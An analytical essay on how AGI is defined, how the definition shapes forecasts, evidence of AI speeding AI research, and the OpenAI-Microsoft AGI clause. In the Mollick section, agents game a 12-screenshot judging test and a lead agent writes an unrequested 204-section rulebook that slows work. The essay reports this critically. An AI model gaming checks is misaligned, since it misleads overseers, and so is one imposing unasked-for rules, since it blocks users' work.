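Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose half the people who sit a hard exam are broadly competent in the field. If 50% of the competent people pass and only 1% of the others do, a pass raises the chance that someone is competent from 50% to 98%. Now suppose half of a group of AI models are broadly competent, but developers have trained all of them on thousands of similar exams. If 80% of the competent models pass and 40% of the others do, a pass raises the chance that a model is competent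 from 50% to only 67%.

So the fourth step in the *Nature* argument is wrong if it means that the same behaviour must always count equally. Accepting this doesn't require a theory of the mind. One remedy is to use tests that a system is unlikely to pass unless it has the ability being tested. Proving new theorems and playing games with unknown rules are much better tests of this kind than exams.

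In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the whole approach, calling it functionalism, the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers designed language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. Treating that resemblance as evidence of thought is circular, because it evaluates the system with the same test used to build it. On this view, we should say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, since "knows" implies a process that may not be there.

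Salvaggio doesn't claim that the models are useless. The "as if" makes little difference for code, because people can check whether code runs. But a lonely person who feels consoled by a chatbot has only words, not company, and a model that writes about police violence has never been hit. Salvaggio fears that people who hear such a system called "generally intelligent" will trust it with decisions that require discernment.

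The charge of circularity is serious against the Turing test, where the whole task is to sound human. It has little force against a mathematical proof whose steps are checked by a computer, because a false step will fail however human the writing sounds. Much of the evidence for expert-level ability can be checked in a similar way, and Salvaggio's own remarks about code come close to granting this. A doubt about understanding remains, and it's hard to see what further test result could remove it.

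*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes a more extreme position, arguing that AGI is impossible. It mainly disputes the argument that, since brains are physical systems and computers can simulate any physical system, a computer could do whatever a brain does. If that argument fails, there is one less reason to think AGI is possible, but that doesn't show AGI is impossible.

### Todd's objection to the label

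The writer Benjamin Todd thinks AI has not yet reached general intelligence, though he finds today's models impressively general and does not object to calling them intelligent. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he compared the models of early 2026 with four prominent definitions: the DeepMind levels, the Hendrycks battery, OpenAI's charter and Geoffrey Hinton's, which requires AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He found that the models met none of these definitions. They were superhuman at some things and worse than almost all people at others.

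Todd's examples have quickly become outdated. One was managing anything that takes more than a couple of days. In November 2026, an engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), the model directed more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and delivered a system that starts on a real laptop, with drivers, file storage and a login screen. This is still quite different from Todd's own example of a long project, organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which depends on another person turning up.

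Todd's main argument doesn't depend on the examples. An AI with important gaps is a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in some process instantly, and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. Output can rise at most tenfold. At 99%, it can rise a hundredfold, but it still depends on how many people are available. At 100%, that limit disappears, and anyone who buys more computers gets more work done. (Other limits remain, such as energy and materials.)

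Todd dislikes the claim that AGI is already here because people who hear it and see that life has gone on much as before may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. They might then be unprepared for systems that really can do almost all human work. He would prefer to drop the term and talk about specific abilities, such as automating AI research.

### Disputes over facts, definitions and minds

Todd contradicts Chen and colleagues much less than their conclusions suggest, and they might disagree little if they used the same comparison. Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, compare a model with an individual person, who lacks most of the skills that other people have. Todd compares it with a skilled person in each kind of work, since those are the people employers hire. A model could easily be more versatile than any one person and still be worse than a professional in most jobs.

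Several of the other disputes are also about definitions. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed that the *Nature* article starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses the requirement to do tasks that need a body as anthropocentric, even though its starting definition was itself about humans. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, in which case the oracle at Delphi might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term to which companies and forecasters have added a good deal of extra meaning.

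Marcus and his co-authors also object to people weakening the original meaning of AGI, but their central disagreement with the *Nature* article is factual. They dispute whether the models' skill carries over to long, unfamiliar and badly described work, which experiments can test. The results so far are mixed. The best models learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do but fall short on ordinary research assignments.

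Maudlin and Salvaggio would not change their minds even if all the experiments went well, because they disagree with the *Nature* article about what a mind is and whether the right behaviour could ever guarantee the presence of one. A company can ignore this question when deciding whether to let a model do its bookkeeping, but it is harder to ignore for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot understands her.

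### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era," which Axios quoted in its headline (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

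Brockman's fuller remarks were more cautious. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought people might later look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave it legal consequences) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also presented the moment as one people would recognise in hindsight. Siegler himself thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

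Brockman's main reason was that Astra can operate a computer much as a person does. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been thinking about this since he joined OpenAI in 2015. He told reporters that the need for people to write connectors between AI and other software had long been a bottleneck, and an AI that operates the programs directly doesn't need them. Anthropic had begun testing the same idea in 2024. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, among other things. Computer use greatly widens the range of tasks a model can attempt, but it doesn't ensure that the model will do them well.

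Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. To show that Astra does, the company would need evidence about a wide range of paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of such work was missing from the launch. Brockman was predicting when people will later say AGI arrived, and no test of Astra can confirm or refute that prediction.

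### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, evidently didn't think that AGI had arrived, because in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* to expect it in two to three years. His forecasts had been getting shorter all year. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. The June forecast pointed to some time between mid-2029 and mid-2031, and the October one to some time between late 2028 and late 2029. The later end of the range therefore moved forward by more than a year and a half in four months. (News outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, as Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes.)

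Hassabis holds that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he finds current systems lacking in consistency and original ideas. In February he proposed a test of originality. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives a different version, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and E = mc².

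The 1911 version gives the system a considerable head start. By then, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which was his first step towards general relativity. A system limited to 1901 would have neither. It would also lack Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements, which Einstein used in his 1905 paper on light, so the 1901 version may be unfairly hard.

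Both versions are attractive because the system can't have seen the answer, but physicists know exactly what a right answer looks like. The test would be difficult to carry out. Developers would have to remove every later preface, footnote and catalogue entry from the old texts. They would also have far less text to train on than today's models get, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. The result would also depend heavily on the question. Asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would give away part of the discovery, because Einstein had to decide for himself that this was the problem to solve.

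Even a perfectly run Einstein test wouldn't test for *human-level* intelligence, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed it. A pass would be very strong evidence of originality, but a system that failed would have done no worse than almost everyone who has ever lived. This fits the *Nature* argument that revolutionary breakthroughs belong at the superhuman level.

### Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2

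Mollick counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In November 2026 he concluded that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Besides the keyboard games and the Auden course, he asked it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and estimated the business's chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped the test before the launch because he worried that the business would charge customers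 for a poor product. The test therefore shows that Fable 5.2 can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

He also asked for original research on entrepreneurship. According to 新智元, the paper was, on first reading, better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. It was 182 pages long. Each time one of the model's own critics raised an objection, the model added another analysis, and never took anything out.

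The same habit caused more trouble in Mollick's largest test, in which Fable 5.2 directed teams of agents that built 3D worlds out of code. The teams made 328 worlds in the first two days. The quality varied, and three teams had independently built a whirlwind of animals (reindeer, manta rays and storks). Mollick told the model to stop building new worlds and polish the ones it had.

The agents turned "polish" into a test in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 screenshots, with AI judges voting blind. The teams soon learned to improve those 12 views and little else. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was an 84-section rulebook that Mollick had never asked for. Every new problem led to a new rule. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and just reading it used up much of an agent's working memory.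 A world now took almost a day to get approved, and output fell from hundreds a day to about ten.

Mollick then had Fable 5.2 set up a separate team of agents as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place. He remarks that if building a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people would not qualify either.

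The comparison with people is partly fair. Mollick accepts that the trouble began with his own vague instruction, and he often couldn't tell whether the team or the manager was at fault. But a good employee writing the eighty-fourth section of a rulebook would probably have asked whether this was what he wanted. The model had critics, fact-checkers and judges on nearly every project. They found and patched faults, but only Mollick questioned whether the work as a whole had become too long or too dull.

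These are demonstrations by one user, who chose the tasks and judged the results without a comparison group. They are most useful as a description of how a very capable model goes wrong. Mollick says the weak spots are now in taste and judgment, where they are harder to describe, rather than in simple errors or invented facts.

Mollick's choice of words also gives some support to Todd. Willison (2025) quotes him using "Jagged AGI" for o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, when o3 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours. The best models of autumn 2026 had a horizon of about a working week. Because the label fits both sets of models, an employer can learn very little from it about which tasks she can hand over.

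### Five definitions applied to the models of late 2026

The best models match or beat professionals at expert-level work in many fields, provided someone describes the task completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

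Whether AI has the versatility of an educated adult is the hardest to judge, because the last published scores on the Hendrycks battery are for GPT-5. Newer models would surely do better, but whether they have long-term memory depends partly on whether the notes they write for themselves count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say the notes don't count.

The proofs of autumn 2026 are impressive, but they don't show that AI can develop scientific theories. AI proved a hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann had already posed, whereas part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which question to ask.

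| Definition of general intelligence | Do the best models of late 2026 meet it? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational imitation | Yes, since 2025 | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than real people |
| Expert-level output across many fields | Yes, when the task is fully described | GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons with professionals in 44 occupations, and later models are much stronger |
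| Versatility of an educated adult | Not shown | GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and nobody has published a full profile of a newer model |
| Most paid work, done independently | No | Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of freelance projects acceptably; none of six newer models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task |
| Original scientific theory | Not shown | AI has settled famous open questions that people had posed, but there is no reported pass of the Einstein test |

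## How does the definition change the forecast?

A forecast of when AI will reach general intelligence depends on the forecaster's definition. When Hassabis says AGI is two to three years away, he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Someone who means fluent conversation could say it arrived in 2025, and the two might still agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2029. Questions in surveys and on forecasting sites are more carefully worded than remarks in interviews, but changing the wording can still move the answer by decades.

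### Every task or every occupation

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them to forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others to forecast "full automation of labor", defined as when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to consider what is feasible, not what firms would adopt, and to ignore work that is meant to be done by a human, such as jury service.

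| Definition | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines better at every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart. The gap was larger in 2022 and already existed in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in 2016 put full automation of labour 122 years away.

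This is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation. Machines should therefore be able to do all occupations no later than they can do all tasks, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Anyone who gives a 50% chance to the first milestone by 2047 should give at least 50% to the second by the same year.

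The definition covers "every task", which includes deciding what to do next. If "task" meant only a short, well-described assignment, a gap would be defensible, because a job also requires noticing which task comes next and so could stay out of reach for longer. Even on that reading, 69 years is a long time for machines to gain that one remaining ability.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking of a particular surgeon may make automation seem further off than thinking of "every task" does. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation"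 but not when they read "task", or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions.

The same survey shows that many respondents had no firm date in mind. When researchers had to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they had to give probabilities for fixed years instead, under the same definition, the 50% point was 34 years away.

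AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the task and occupation answers and reporting a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This is more honest than choosing the median that suits one's argument. But part of the 55-year range comes from how the questions were worded, and more evidence about AI would not narrow that part.

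A third definition would give yet another date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of experts about machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could pass this test without fully automating a single occupation. If every job consisted of 20 equally important tasks and machines could do 19 of them, they would have reached 95%, but each job would still need a person to do the remaining task.

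### What would settle the Metaculus questions?

Metaculus, the forecasting site, avoids some of this vagueness by listing tests that a system must pass. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. Each requires a single integrated system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test in text, of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, using text, images and sound |
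| Language or knowledge | 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | Better than 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark |
| Games or physical skill | Explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |
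| Median forecast, late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

A system could pass all four tests in either column without having the ability named in the title. None of the tests requires it to remember a correction the following week, deal with a client who changes her mind or notice that a report has missed the point. Longterm Wiki cautions that a system passing the "general" tests may not be able to act independently enough to replace workers.

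If a person did well on all four tests, we could reasonably infer that she had many other abilities, because people's abilities tend to go together. The same inference is much weaker for a model, because developers can train it for each test separately. Requiring one integrated system prevents a company from combining a chatbot with a separate game-playing program, but the company could still train one model on all four kinds of test.

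The question can also stay open after a system has the required abilities. The "weakly general" rules require that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A model that has read much of the internet has almost certainly seen more, so a system that can prove new theorems could be disqualified from the school mathematics test because of its training data. Somebody also has to run the Turing test, and the contest that the rules refer to no longer takes place.

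This may be why the median forecast for weakly general AI moved later by more than a year, even though AI improved very quickly over the same period. On Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was 2026 in early 2025. It was June 2028 at one point in 2026, then September 2027 by late October. By October, the forecast also gave a 25% probability to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either some forecasters thought an existing system would turn out to qualify, or they had not updated their answers.

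Answers to a related question indicate that forecasters may be responding more to the questions' titles than to their tests. The median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI. Adding medians gives an approximate date, and only 357 people answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it would be odd to expect a superintelligence that can't yet assemble a model car, unless forecasters think of superintelligence as purely mental and remember that the "general" question includes robotics.

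### A forecast that depends on one ability

Some important forecasts don't require a definition of general intelligence. Suppose an AI system can do AI research but can't cook, comfort anyone or run a shop. It could still speed up the development of its successors, which might learn to do these things sooner. How fast AI as a whole improves could then depend mainly on one restricted ability.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October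 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's wording is narrower because it refers to "well-specified tasks", which exclude much of the work on which models still disappoint employers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes the same point and adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

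The public evidence is mainly a trend in model scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

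The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The recent internal models make that reading much less plausible. But "twice as fast" assumes that the index has equal units, which nobody has shown.

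METR has better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and received no payment from Anthropic, which makes its estimate considerably more credible than a company's own claim. But outsiders can't check whether AI caused most of the acceleration, because METR's reasons for concluding that it did are in the redacted material.

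### How much must AI help to double progress?

The claim that "AI has doubled the speed of research" can refer to very different amounts of help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. AI research assistants mainly affect the methods.

Let s be the yearly progress from better methods and c the yearly progress from more computing power. Total progress is s + c. To double the total while c stays the same, progress from methods has to rise from s to 2s + c. If s and c were equal, methods must improve three times as fast. If s was twice c, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

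Finding better methods also takes both people and computers, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling progress with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

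The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and Cotra says her own figure could easily be much higher or lower. But her calculation shows that "AI makes our researchers ten times as productive" and "AI has doubled our progress" may describe the same company.

A company could find its AI tools extremely useful and still see hardly any change in how fast its models improve. If AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive, progress on methods would rise by a factor of the square root of 1.5, or about 22%. If methods had been half of total progress, the total would rise by only 11%.

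### The superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls its main milestone a "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches it when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This standard is demanding but covers only one kind of work. The group uses a separate term, "top-expert-dominating AI", for systems better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

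In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment, he and his colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's work as the biggest single reason for the change and gives a 35–65% chance that the broader milestone will arrive before 2028.

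They use several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- The group's main model, restricted to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

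The February date deserves the least weight. METR's figures imply that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. Keeping only the simulated futures that match it means relying on rare outcomes from a model that has just proved badly wrong. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

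The other methods are simpler, but they aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If that company is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several of the methods will be wrong together. Lifland and colleagues say that the self-reports may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

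Getting from the narrow milestone to the broad one requires assuming that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly improve models at every kind of office work. It could quickly make them better at anything that a program can score, but it is much less clear whether it could do the same for taste in writing or for understanding what a client wants. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and expect AI to take much longer to automate all office work.

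### Google DeepMind found no such acceleration

METR's finding contrasts with one Google published a month earlier, that AI was not significantly speeding up its own research as a whole. Decrypt reported that the lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab put this down to more computing power and organisational investment.

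The two findings are about different companies, so they don't contradict each other. They may also measure different things. On Cotra's simple model, an AI system that makes Google's researchers 1.5 times as productive would speed up overall progress by about a tenth, which a company could reasonably call insignificant. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change at Anthropic.

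A real difference between the companies probably remains. Anthropic may have had better models for its own researchers to use, or may have changed how it works sooner. One of the two measurements may also be wrong. Google assessed itself, while METR assessed Anthropic as an outsider but had to withhold much of its evidence. Until someone assesses both companies by the same method, forecasters shouldn't assume that Anthropic's pace is typical of the whole industry.

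### Could many services do the work of one general agent?

Both the Metaculus questions and most talk of AGI assume that one system will have all the abilities. The engineer K. Eric Drexler challenged this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that a large collection of specialised AI services could have the effects people expect from a single general agent.

His argument begins with AI research, which consists of tasks such as proposing a design, writing code and running tests. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each step makes it quicker to build the next service. Eventually, one of the services is building new services on request. The collection can then take on almost any task somebody wants done, even if each part is narrow. Nobody needs to build an agent that has general intelligence and long-term goals of its own at any stage.

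If Drexler is right, the answer to "When will the first general AI system appear?" could be "never", even in a world where machines do nearly all the work. That world would meet the definition in the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, because the survey specified what machines can do *collectively*, but it would not meet the definitions in the Metaculus questions.

Progress since 2019 has not closely followed Drexler's picture. Companies found that a single model trained on a huge variety of text could do many jobs better than programs built for each one, and most users now turn to a handful of such models. One reason is that real-world tasks are rarely sorted in advance by the service they need. But people still use these models much as Drexler described, by giving them limited assignments and combining the results. The 1,000 sub-agents that built an operating system for an engineer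 at Anthropic in November were a collection of services in this sense, though a single general model directed them.

A collection of services can't make up for an ability that all of them lack. If no available service can identify interesting research findings, combining a thousand of them won't help. Drexler's argument therefore changes what a forecaster should count, but by itself it gives no reason to expect the effects sooner.

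### Were past forecasts wrong about progress or about its effects?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

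The largest errors were about measured capability, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, came in November, after he wrote. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

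Researchers had also misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22, and solve a Millennium problem in 27. They evidently assumed that tasks that are harder for people would take machines longer to master.

"Almost everyone" is too strong for short-range forecasts, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of that year:

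| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd, who was more optimistic than most members of a different panel, expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September of that year. Both groups were informed, yet their forecasts differed widely, and the group forecasting less far ahead did far better.

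Forecasts of economic effects have a different record. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. But revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may be too high.

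A forecaster who expected slow progress and small economic effects was wrong about the progress and right about the effects. That isn't much of a success, because given her view of how AI changes the economy, she should have expected larger effects once she learned how capable the models would be. Firms can buy AI quickly, which raises revenue, but they take much longer to reorganise their work, so neither revenue nor wider economic effects are a good substitute for a measure of ability.

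The AI 2027 scenario shows that the two kinds of error can go in opposite directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Yet by their group's reading of METR's assessment, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue is ahead too, with Anthropic earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

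Predicting an effect from a test score therefore requires a separate forecast, which is often poor. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that AI companies would double the speed of their research once models had time horizons of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. But METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, when the best public models had a horizon of about one working week. The same post also allows for the opposite mistake, listing the possibility that models could reach the top of the best benchmarks without becoming AGI.

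### What a well-posed forecast specifies

People don't need to agree on what intelligence is to make a forecast they can check. For example, they could forecast whether, on 31 December 2028, an AI system on public sale will be able to complete at least half of 240 new freelance projects at least as well as the freelancers did, as rated by human judges. The system would have to work without human help and for less than the freelancers charged. An independent group would choose the projects in the same way as those in the Remote Labor Index and keep them secret until the test.

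This question specifies whether one system has to do everything, which tasks count, whom the system must match and how often it must succeed. It also specifies the cost, the amount of help and who judges. A forecaster can answer it with a probability, such as 70%, whereas "AGI by 2028" leaves each reader to fill in the details. She should also say whether she assumes, as the AI Futures Project does, that governments and companies let development continue. Otherwise, a pause would make a good forecast of technical progress look bad.

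The question is still only about what AI can do. Whether clients will then hire fewer freelancers depends on prices, trust, law and how easily they can tell good work from bad, so it needs a separate question with its own measure and date. An example is "Will freelancers' income from projects of this kind be less than half its 2026 level by the end of 2030?" Someone could give the first question 80% and the second 20% without contradicting herself.

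## What depends on the wording in law, contracts and safety rules?

A vague term makes a forecast hard to check. In a contract, it can cost someone billions of dollars, because the parties have agreed on a word but not on the event it refers to. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for almost seven years.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would have no right to AGI itself. According to The Decoder, the purpose of this exclusion was to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use.

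At first, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI. In late 2023, VentureBeat reported that the decision belonged to the six board members of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. He thought a "big dispute" was possible if the nonprofit's mission conflicted with Microsoft's interest in profit.

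The board would have needed a definition of AGI, and OpenAI has used several. The charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The contract apparently had another. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

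A profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures earnings rather than ability. A popular chatbot full of advertising might pass without being able to do most jobs, while a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis but earned nothing would fail. The test also fit poorly with the clause's purpose, because OpenAI could withhold AGI from its investors only once its systems could earn them everything they were due.

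In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI could still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it (OpenAI, 2025). *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) explains that Microsoft had reportedly worried about a premature declaration based on one high-performing model.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
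|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No role for AGI in the announced terms |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Runs through 2032 and includes AGI; exclusive only until AGI | Runs through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Not public | End when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes sooner | Not mentioned in the announcement |
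| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Not public | End when the panel verifies AGI | Run through 2030, up to a total cap |

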